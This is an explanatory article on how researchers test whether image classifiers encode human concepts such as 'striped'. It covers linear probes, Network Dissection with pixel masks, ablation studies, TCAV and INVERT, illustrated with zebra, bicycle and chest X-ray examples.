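# Testing whether neural networks encode human concepts without pixel-level ground truth

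## What it means to test a network for a concept

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra", "church" or "beer glass". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled photographs. Nobody programs a definition of a stripe into the network, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it has come to encode stripes, wheels or fur.

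In these experiments, a concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an image, such as a colour, texture, part or object. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, defines a concept more broadly as any distinct, reusable unit of information, including those people have no word for. Tests that start from human labels cannot detect these unnamed concepts.

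People want such tests mostly because classifiers pick up accidental cues. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found that a widely used classifier recognised basketball more by the players' jerseys than by the ball, and that 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected showed a jersey. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, point to skin-cancer models that relied on skin markings or band-aids, and argue for auditing medical models before deployment. The tests also check explanations, since software now attaches descriptions like "responds to stripes" to parts of networks, and some are wrong.

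### A network that recognises zebras

A common example is testing a network that recognises zebras for the concept "striped". *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) still includes this pairing among its 41 pairs of concept and class. A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The first layer computes new numbers from these, and each later layer computes from the output of the one before. The last layer holds one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Nearly every neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation.

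Researchers developed most of these tests on convolutional networks, a kind of image network whose neurons are grouped into channels. A channel applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of values, one per region, called its activation map. If a channel responds to stripes, its map for a zebra photograph has high values over the animal's flanks and low values over the sky. Averaging the map gives one number for the whole photograph.

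A unit is anything in the network that yields a single number of this sort. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) includes single neurons, single channels and directions in activation space. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so each photograph becomes one point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and its value for a photograph is how far along that direction the photograph's point lies.

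### Three claims in one phrase

"The network encodes stripes" can mean that the concept is readable from the activations, that some unit is dedicated to it, or that the output depends on it. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

The standard instrument for readability is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher runs labelled photographs through the zebra network, some with stripes and some without, stops at one layer and records the activations *h* of each photograph. The researcher then fits weights *w* and an offset *b* in the formula

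p = σ(w · h + b)

so that p comes out near 1 for striped photographs and near 0 for the rest. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The zebra network itself stays as it was. If the probe goes on to sort new photographs correctly, the layer holds the information. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) spells out the usual inference: success of this kind counts as evidence that the model has learned the concept.

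Researchers keep the formula this simple because a sufficiently elaborate decoder could tell from the raw pixels whether a photograph shows stripes, so the presence of information tells us very little about the network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information from information in a usable format. Linear decodability is the common stand-in for the latter, on the assumption that a later layer could pick up the information in one step. Even a linear probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Researchers who probe language models guard against this with control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they assign random labels to words and check how well the probe learns them.

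A good probe still shows only that the network could use the concept. One example from Baker and colleagues is a network trained only to name objects. An object's pose is a nuisance variable for this task, yet a linear decoder can recover it from the intermediate layers. The decoder cannot recover it from the input or the output.

A good probe for stripes does not imply that the network has a unit for stripes. The probe may draw on dozens of channels that respond to features such as sharp edges, fur and fences, with only their weighted sum tracking stripes. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single channel for a concept with a learned combination of channels, mainly in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Combinations did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. In tests of whether a concept was present anywhere in an image, accuracy for most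 kinds of concept kept improving until the combination had about 50 channels. Many individual channels also helped encode more than one concept, which makes sense because a layer usually has far fewer channels than a complex scene has nameable properties. It would therefore be quite ordinary for a zebra network to have no unit for stripes, even if a probe could read "striped" perfectly.

Even if the network has a channel that fires on stripes and little else, the zebra score may not depend on that channel. The later layers might give it almost no weight, and the network might recognize zebras by horse shapes and savannah grass instead. To find out, researchers have to switch the channel off, or edit the stripes out of the photograph, and see what happens to the score.

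Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched units off one at a time in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Switching off a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the unit's importance to these categories.

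Rane and colleagues gave a clear example of a concept that can be read from a network's activations but that the network does not use. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that never contained one artefact, the view through a microscope lens. They then pasted the artefact into test photographs, more and more often into those of melanomas. The classifier could not have learned to rely on something absent from its training, yet the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact rose with its correlation with melanoma, reaching 12 percent of the total over all the concepts and classes they tested. Using their own measure, which divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts, they found that the early layers carried the artefact and the later layers filtered it out. In a second classifier, trained with the artefact in 40 percent of the melanoma photographs,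 it persisted through to the output.

The evidence suggests that actual zebra classifiers depend on stripes, along with other features. Ghorbani and colleagues cut out the image patches that mattered most for a class, such as zebra skin, and scattered them over a blank background. The classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the resulting zebra collages "zebra", although none contained an intact animal. *Best of both worlds* (2021) reports a zebra model that relied mostly on stripes and the presence of an animal, while grassy backgrounds also raised the score. Neither result requires a single unit that detects stripes, because the score can depend on a pattern spread over a whole layer. Zebra skin is also a narrower concept than "striped", so a network could depend on zebra skin without responding to a striped shirt.

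*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tests separately whether a network encodes a concept and whether its output depends on that concept. A linear probe checks for the concept in an internal representation, and another procedure deletes the direction that carries it. If the output depends on the concept, performance on the classes that need it should then drop to chance. The networks passed the probe-based tests but failed the causal ones. This failure may be due more to the deletion procedure than to the networks. The procedure removes only linear information and, in most of the experiments, only the most salient direction, so a second copy of the concept could survive.

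### What a test consists of

Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that evaluate descriptions of units and found that seemingly different methods have the same structure. Each method uses a set of images, called the probing dataset. Each image has a label that records whether the concept is present, and these labels, listed in order, form the concept label vector. The unit's activations on the same images form a second list of the same length, and a score compares the two lists.

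Their toy example has six images: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so its activations are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. One possible score is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 2/3 and "animal" 1/2, which is the order one would want. If the score is instead the share of active images that show the concept, "animal" and "pet" both score 1. Real activations are rarely 0 or 1, so the tester either sets a threshold or picks a score that works on the raw values, such as a correlation.

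The labels can come from an existing dataset, human raters or another model. A tester can also generate new images from a written description and use the description as the label. Methods that don't use hand-drawn masks differ from the older ones mainly in where they get their labels.

Labels also differ in how much they specify. An image-level label records only whether a concept appears in the photograph. A pixel mask marks where it appears, so a tester can apply a stricter test and check whether a unit's activation map is high in those pixels. Network Dissection, the best-known test of this type, scores the overlap between the map and the mask. Masks are especially useful when concepts occur together. Suppose every striped photograph in the probing dataset shows a zebra on grassland, and no other photograph shows grass. A unit for grass then gets the same image-level score as a unit for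 stripes. With a mask, the tester could tell them apart, because the grass unit's map covers the ground and not the animal. A tester who has only image-level labels must choose other images that show the concepts separately, such as striped shirts, zebras on bare sand and plain horses on grass.

Masks take a lot of work to draw, and for many concepts nobody has drawn them. Fong and Vedaldi used Broden, the Network Dissection dataset of more than 60,000 images. All 1,189 concepts they used had image-level labels, but only 682 had masks. Textures, such as "striped", had no masks.

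Labels provide ground truth about an image, such as whether a photograph shows stripes. However detailed they are, they can't establish whether the network encodes stripes, which is what the test should discover. Researchers can sometimes arrange to know this in advance, as Rane and colleagues did by keeping the microscope artefact out of the training photographs. They also ran simulations with images of simple shapes and 100 candidate concepts, and found by intervening in the simulation that only 15 of the concepts influenced the network's activations. Even with every label known to be correct, the importance that a linear probe gave to irrelevant concepts grew eight- to twelvefold as their correlation with relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6.

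### What would count as evidence

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) gives the most explicit standard for such claims in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. For people, he says, a concept applies to some things and not to others, and having it enables a person to do something. A child who has learned addition, for example, can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben applies both roles to networks. A part of a model, whether a single unit or a combination of many, represents a learned concept if it is active when the model processes instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating that part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A match between activations and labels meets only the first condition. In the zebra network, a stripe channel would have to fire on stripes, and removing it would have to take away whatever stripes contributed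 to recognising zebras.

By this standard, he finds the evidence uneven. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts. Parts of a network trained for one task work well for other tasks, which would be odd if the network had learned only quirks of its dataset. Experiments with concept activation vectors (directions fitted to example images) also support this view. But a classifier can label a photograph of a panda a "gibbon" after a change too faint for people to notice, so networks must also use features that people do not.

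He is much more sceptical that single units represent concepts. Network Dissection counts a unit as matching a concept at an IoU of 0.04, and even the best examples its inventors show reach only about 0.3. In one network, up to 37 units match "airplane". By his reading of Zhou and colleagues, removing a unit reduces performance on a class by about 8 percent on average. He also relies on experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, summarised in their *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), in which networks trained with a penalty against units that favour particular classes performed as well as before, and sometimes better. His paper closes with a challenge to show him a network whose individual units coactivate with human concepts and whose predictions lose those concepts when those units are removed.

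The definition seems right, or at least hard to weaken without losing part of what people mean by "encodes". The conclusion about single units is less certain. Freiesleben expects that deleting all 37 airplane units would do little harm, but he cites no experiment that tested this, and a result from Zhou and colleagues suggests otherwise. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. They chose the units by how much their removal reduced accuracy, not by how well they matched a concept, so this does not refute him. But it does suggest that a small loss after removing one unit is weak evidence of anything, because other units may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos show that a network can work without selective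 units, but an ordinary network that has such units may still be using them.

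## Tests that need every pixel labelled

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel of a network as a tool for outlining one kind of thing in photographs. They ran labelled photographs through the network, marked the regions where each channel was most active, and measured how well these regions matched the outlines people had drawn around lamps, wheels or grass. The network needs no retraining, so labelling the photographs is the only laborious part.

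### The Broden dataset

The labels come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

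| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | An outlined region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | An outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | An outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Single pixels, which a program names |

A longer version of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives the total as 1,197 concepts. That is less than the sum of the rows, presumably because some names appear under more than one kind of concept.

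Textures have no masks, so even the classic test can show only whether a unit fires on pictures of striped things, not whether it fires on the stripes themselves.

### From activations to a score

To set a threshold T for each unit, the tester first runs all of Broden through the network and collects every value in the unit's activation maps. T is the value that only 0.5 percent of them exceed.

Activation maps are coarse. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier used in many of these studies, the map has 14 by 14 values for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The tester enlarges the map to the size of the concept mask by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of nearby values in the original map. The unit's mask consists of all pixels whose values are at or above T.

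The score compares the unit's mask M with the concept's mask L:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include every image that has at least one label of the same kind as the concept. For "wheel", that means all images with labelled parts, including those without wheels.

Suppose that in a photograph of a bicycle the unit's mask covers 500 pixels, the mask for "wheel" covers 2,000, and 400 pixels lie in both. Together the masks cover 500 + 2,000 − 400 = 2,100 pixels, so the IoU is 400/2,100, or 0.19. If the dataset also includes a photograph of a chair without wheels, and the unit fires on 400 pixels of its round seat, the overlap is still 400 but the union grows to 2,500, and the score falls to 0.16. The overlaps and unions are each summed over all images before dividing, so false alarms in any image lower the unit's score.

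A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04. If several concepts exceed that threshold, the unit is named after the one with the highest IoU. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count how many different concepts have at least one detector.

The 0.5 percent threshold affects which names the units get. Zhou and colleagues found that a stricter threshold misses some objects, while a looser one favours general properties such as colours and textures. For example, one of their units responds to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold both are labelled "brown".

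### What the method found

Bau and colleagues compared four network designs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152), trained to recognise either objects or places. Deeper designs had detectors for more concepts, and so did networks trained on places, perhaps because recognising a place involves recognising many objects. Most detectors in the early layers were for colours and textures, while object and part detectors appeared mostly in the last layer. Bau and colleagues also tested networks trained without human labels. One that had learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is reassuring because it had never received a colour photograph as input.

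For exact counts, a recent source is Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, who still score their results against Broden with the 0.04 cut-off. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, 414 of the 512 units passed, matching 204 different concepts. But 269 of these units matched a scene and 26 a texture, for which Broden has only whole-image labels. That leaves 119 units, fewer than a quarter of the layer, whose names rest on knowing where in the picture the concept is. (Their own method, which searches for directions in activation space without using labels, found 407 directions that matched 269 concepts. It needed Broden only to name and score them.)

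Directions can match concepts too. To test whether single units are special, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on places, which replaced its 256 units with 256 mixtures of them. The number of matched concepts fell by 80 percent, even though a rotation loses no information and the network gives exactly the same answers if the later layers undo it.

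This result does not hold in every layer. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, to each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation on a ResNet-50 with this step removed at the tested layer, and on ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no such step there. In both, the random mixtures were as interpretable as the units. So whether single units are the natural place to look may depend on the layer.

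Bau and colleagues also had people rate the automatic names. The raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the last layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic names, compared with 91 percent of names written by other people. For the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The test was weakest on textures, the kind of concept that includes "striped". Zhou and colleagues report that even in the last layer, raters accepted 39 percent of the automatic texture names, compared with 96 percent of the human ones.

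### Joining masks with AND, OR and NOT

One word often describes a unit poorly, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed descriptions that are logical formulas. Masks make this easy because they can be combined pixel by pixel. "Water OR river" covers every pixel in either mask, "bed AND bedroom" covers only the pixels in both, and "NOT blue" covers every pixel outside the blue mask. The combined mask then gets an IoU score like any other.

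Mu and Andreas tested a ResNet-18 trained on places, with 1,105 concepts. Trying every formula is impractical, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) puts the full search in this setting at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. They used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. This can miss the best formula if it begins with a pair of concepts that scores poorly.

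The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some rise was certain because the longer search includes the single concepts, so the higher average is weak evidence that the formulas are right. Individual cases are more convincing. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula joins bullrings with baseball fields, tennis courts and several other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and reaches 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single word. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69 percent described something coherent. The other 31 percent of units fired for at least some unrelated things.

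Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. A unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a photograph blue, the predictions of this network and several others changed to "grotto". This is better evidence than overlap, though they warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

### Is 0.04 a match?

The bicycle example supports Freiesleben's complaint about the low cut-off, which its inventors do not justify. If the unit's mask covers 500 pixels and the wheels' mask covers 2,000, an overlap of 97 pixels is enough to pass, so about four fifths of the region where the unit fires could lie outside the wheels.

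An IoU of 0.3 is more impressive than "30 percent" sounds. A mask of 500 pixels can't score more than 500/2,000, or 0.25, against a mask of 2,000, even if it lies entirely inside. The threshold limits each unit's mask to about 0.5 percent of the dataset's pixels. A colour that fills an eighth of all pixels could therefore never score above 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if every pixel in the unit's mask had that colour. A mask of the same size placed on random pixels would score at most about 0.005 on any colour. So 0.04 is well above chance for a single comparison, but the test makes more than a thousand comparisons for each unit and keeps the best score. The rotation experiment gives a more realistic baseline. In that experiment, random mixtures of units still matched a fifth as many concepts as the real units did.

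Freiesleben adds that in the ResNet, the architecture with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass even this threshold, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. The first point does not hold for every network, since 414 of the 512 units in the ResNet-18 pass. The second is harder to answer, although there is no reason to expect a network to have a unit for every word in a list that people compiled for other purposes.

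Bau and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint. They write that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, but that the "relative orderings remain stable" across networks. That is a good defence of comparisons between networks, such as whether VGG-16 has more detectors than AlexNet, but it doesn't help establish whether one particular unit detects wheels. Anyone asking about a single unit should look at its score and at the images, and should also check separately whether IoU is a sound score.

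### Switching the units off

Overlap can't show that the network uses a concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, addressed this by switching units off. They also replaced the human masks for the test images with masks from a segmentation model, a network that assigns labels to every pixel. This model was trained on ADE20K, a collection whose masks were drawn by people, but it could then label any new photograph. Its average IoU against human masks was only 23.4 percent on objects and 28.8 percent on parts, so a unit could get a low score because the model's mask was wrong.

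They examined a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, using the top 1 percent of activations instead of the top 0.5 percent. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, but when used to classify whole photographs from another dataset, it separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. A unit with a low IoU can evidently still be useful for detecting whether a concept is present somewhere in a photograph.

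For the class "ski resort", the four units whose removal most reduced accuracy matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four to zero lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to guessing, but hardly changed accuracy over all 365 classes. When the other 492 units were removed instead, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7 percent accuracy. Results were similar for the other classes.

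As in the earlier ablation study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the experimenters chose the units by the damage their removal caused, and looked up the matching concepts afterwards. The four units match snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the network plausibly recognises ski resorts by these things. This does not show that removing the units for snow takes away the network's ability to respond to snow, which Freiesleben's standard requires.

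Bau and colleagues came closer to that standard with another kind of network, which generates pictures of churches. This time they chose units by their IoU. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels, averaged over 10,000 generated pictures, and left the buildings intact. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the network now drew the wall and windows behind it. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the network must also encode trees elsewhere. Still, this is about the best evidence from this line of work that units matching a concept also affect how the network handles that concept. However, a classifier may be organised differently from a network that generates pictures.

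### What masks buy

Masks can separate concepts that occur together, like the zebras and grass in the earlier example. Airplanes and tarmac are a real case for the place-recognising VGG-16, which learned about airplanes from classes such as "airfield", "runway" and "hangar", where the two tend to appear together.

Pixel-level labels also let a formula such as "water AND NOT blue" pick out the water that isn't blue. With image-level labels, the formula would exclude any photograph of a brown river under a blue sky.

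### What masks cost

Outlining objects by hand is slow. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports that workers needed more than 22 hours per 1,000 outlines for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 2.5 million outlined objects. That is about 79 seconds per object, or about 55,000 hours in all. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) gives a figure of 122 seconds per object, including the time to find and name it.

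Labelling a complete scene takes much longer. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports more than an hour and a half per street photograph, including quality control. In the driving dataset *MUSES* (2024), 2,500 images took 11,827 hours, or nearly five hours each.

ADE20K, which supplied Broden's scenes and many of its objects and parts, was labelled by a single annotator, Adela Barriuso, after whom it is named (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) compared her labels on 20 images with those of two experienced outside annotators. They outlined 16 regions per image on average, while she had outlined 29, and even the better of the two gave a different name to the object in 14.9 percent of the pixels. A unit can therefore lose points for firing on something that is in the image but that nobody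 outlined.

*Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) cites measurements of 20 seconds per image for image-level labels and 239.7 seconds for labels on every pixel, about twelve times as long. *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) explains that the 20 seconds are for a dataset with 20 classes, at one second per class. At that rate, checking one photograph for all of Broden's 1,197 concepts would take about 20 minutes, so labelling a long list of concepts is slow even without masks.

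Better software has cut labelling times, and *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) describes semi-automatic tools that speed up the work on street scenes. But *Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation* (2021) points out that as long as a person has to attend to every object, the work grows in proportion to the number of masks. The alternative is to have a model draw every mask, which *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) does even for concepts that the user names freely.

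A second limitation is that the test can only return names that are in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit for the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. A unit for the legs of wooden stools could also fail, because its overlap with whole chairs is too small. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It was clear to them from the pictures that the unit detects vertical rails, which nobody had labelled. Longer formulas can sometimes work around a missing word like this, if a person looks at the pictures and guesses it. When a unit matches nothing, the tester can't tell whether it encodes no human concept or one that is missing from the dataset.

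Both methods also need an activation map to lay over the mask, so they mainly suit convolutional networks. *CoSy* (2024) notes this limitation for the compositional version.

### Chest X-rays

The vocabulary problem is worst for networks that do something other than recognise everyday objects and places. Broden's labels for things like bedrooms and bicycles are no use for testing a network that analyses X-rays. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, therefore applied Network Dissection with labels from two other public datasets. One has bounding boxes (rectangles around the affected area) for eight diseases. The other has pixel masks for signs of disease, parts of the lung and medical apparatus. Together they gave 14 concepts, compared with about 1,200 in Broden. The researchers kept the 0.5 percent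 threshold and the 0.04 cut-off.

Their most interesting result came from training the same network twice on labelled X-rays, the second time giving extra weight to diseases with few examples. The first version had 65 detectors and the second had 100, with many more for pneumonia, although the second was no better at diagnosis by the usual measures. They also trained networks only to tell healthy X-rays from unhealthy ones. Without the extra weight, most of the detectors were for an enlarged heart and related signs, which suggests that the network was relying on an easy cue. With the extra weight, detectors for pneumonia and other lung conditions appeared as well. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate networks might well want to know which conditions each one has detectors for.

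Khakzar and colleagues defend the cut-off as its inventors do, by saying that the comparison between models matters most. Their labels are rougher, though, because a rectangle around a diseased area takes in healthy tissue too, so even a unit that traced the disease exactly would lose points. Their score is also more lenient in one respect, because they add up the overlap only over images that contain the concept. In the bicycle example, this would mean leaving out the photograph of the chair. A unit that lights up the same patch of lung in every patient therefore loses no points for doing so in the healthy ones.

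## Tests that need only example images

Nobody has drawn masks for most of the signs of disease that a hospital might want to test in its X-ray network, but the hospital may well have thirty images that show a given sign. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to run a test with little more than that. The tester needs one folder of images with the concept and one without it, which can be a random selection. People only have to sort images, not draw on them, and the concept can be anything they can find pictures of. (Researchers have since also filled the folders with generated images, or derived the result from text.)

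### TCAV

The method, TCAV (short for "testing with concept activation vectors"), starts with a linear probe. To test for "striped", the tester fits the probe to separate the images in the two folders using the activations h(x) of each image x at one layer. The probe's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, with most of the striped photographs on one side. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the direction perpendicular to this surface, pointing to the striped side. It is the probe's weight vector w scaled to length 1.

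The next step is to check whether the zebra score rises when the activations move a little way along v. If g is the part of the network that computes the zebra score from this layer's activations, the sensitivity for one photograph is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [g(h(x) + εv) − g(h(x))] / ε = ∇g(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇g lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for some zebra photograph is (2, −1). Then S = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The tester repeats this for all zebra photographs and reports

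TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

The score depends only on the sign of S. A score of 0.9 means that the step would help for 90 percent of the zebra images, even if only slightly, so it doesn't show that stripes matter a lot.

Even two folders of random images produce a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept folder and new random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compare the concept's scores directly with those of CAVs fitted to pairs of random folders, and accept the concept only if the averages differ at p < 0.01. These tests do catch errors. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras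 but failed the significance test.

Repeated runs can't reveal a problem with the concept images, because every run uses the same ones. If the striped photographs share something besides stripes, every run can pick it up, and the result will still look stable.

Using just 30 search-engine images per concept, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for classifying zebras, red for fire engines, and "arms" for dumbbells. They also ran a test with an approximately known answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the pictures, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then measured how much each network relied on the images by testing it without the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the image, and the TCAV score for the image was high in all four. For cucumbers, both reliance on the image and its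 TCAV score rose as the captions became less accurate. When 50 people judged the same networks from heat maps of important pixels, they picked the more important cue only 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The match between TCAV scores and reliance on the image is encouraging, but choosing between an image and a caption is much easier than most questions people would want to ask.

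### The difference of two means

A simpler way to get a vector is to average the activations of each folder and subtract:

v ∝ μ(concept) − μ(control)

*FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the mean of all the images instead of the control mean. This gives the same direction, because the overall mean lies on the line between the two folder means.

The classifier's vector and the mean difference can point in quite different directions. Suppose one channel responds to both stripes and brightness, and a second responds only to brightness. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second channel from the first, which cancels the brightness. The classifier therefore gives the second channel a negative weight, even though stripes have no effect on that channel. If the zebra score depends on the second channel, the TCAV score changes for a reason unrelated to stripes. The mean difference avoids this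 as long as the two folders are equally bright on average.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the classifier and the mean difference on images where they could add or remove the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They used the change in activations between an image with the concept and the same image without it as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction, while the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

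They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a beak, with all other parts random. A network that classifies these birds correctly has to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With the mean difference, it was as far away as possible in VGG-16 and EfficientNet. The classifier versions fell short in those two networks, but did equally well in a ResNet-18. (The comparison counts only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0, which would mean that the beak counts against its own class, looks as good as a score of 1.)

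A classifier is better for testing whether a concept can be read from a layer, while the mean difference is a better starting point for testing whether the output depends on that concept.

### Scoring single units with INVERT

Image-level labels can also replace masks in tests of single units. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, do this with a method they call INVERT. It takes one number per image from the unit, usually the average of its activation map, and scores it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, AUC has a simple meaning. Pair every image that shows the concept with every image that doesn't:

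AUC = (pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation) / (all pairs)

If a unit's activations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three striped photographs and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on three plain ones, the striped photograph has the higher activation in 8 of the 9 possible striped-plain pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless unit about 0.5. The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and the standard Mann–Whitney test gives the probability of a departure from 0.5 at least this large arising by chance.

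INVERT names the unit after the concept with the highest AUC. It can also search for formulas with AND, OR and NOT, as Mu and Andreas did, but it is much faster because it combines yes-or-no labels instead of masks.

To check the names, Bykov and colleagues used the output neurons of classifiers, whose correct names are known. INVERT named 73 percent of them correctly in a ResNet-18 and 87 percent in a DenseNet-161, while Network Dissection named 19 percent correctly in each. This comparison put Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because these neurons have no activation map and the masks were only filled-in rectangles. A fairer comparison used two segmentation networks, which do produce maps. In one, INVERT was right for 98.8 percent of neurons and Network Dissection for 95.1 percent, and in the other they tied at 95.2 percent. Network Dissection's use of location gave it no advantage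 there, but output neurons trained to detect one object each are about the easiest units to name.

A high AUC can mislead when the concept is rare. The probing dataset in most of these experiments had 50,000 images, with 50 for each class. A unit with an AUC of 0.98 for one class still ranks about 1,000 other images above the average image of that class, so its strongest activations may be for something else. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that the description must cover. For one ResNet-18 unit, a formula naming three kinds of vehicle had an AUC of 0.96 but covered 0.3 percent of the images. A broader formula, for public transport and motor vehicles, covered 1.6 percent and had an AUC of 0.82.

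As with Broden, INVERT can only give a unit a name that is on its list. It labelled another unit in the ResNet-18 "African chameleon", but the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, after Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with random Chinese text written over them and 50 with Latin text. The unit had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the classifier apparently used Chinese watermarks as evidence of cardboard boxes. Making the Chinese-text images required no masks, but the researchers had to suspect what to look for.

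### When all the basketballs are orange

Suppose the folder for "basketball" contains only orange balls, and few of the control images contain anything orange. A direction for "orange" then separates the folders just as well as a direction for "basketball" does, and the tester will label either one "basketball". INVERT has the same problem, since a unit for orange would get a high AUC for "basketball".

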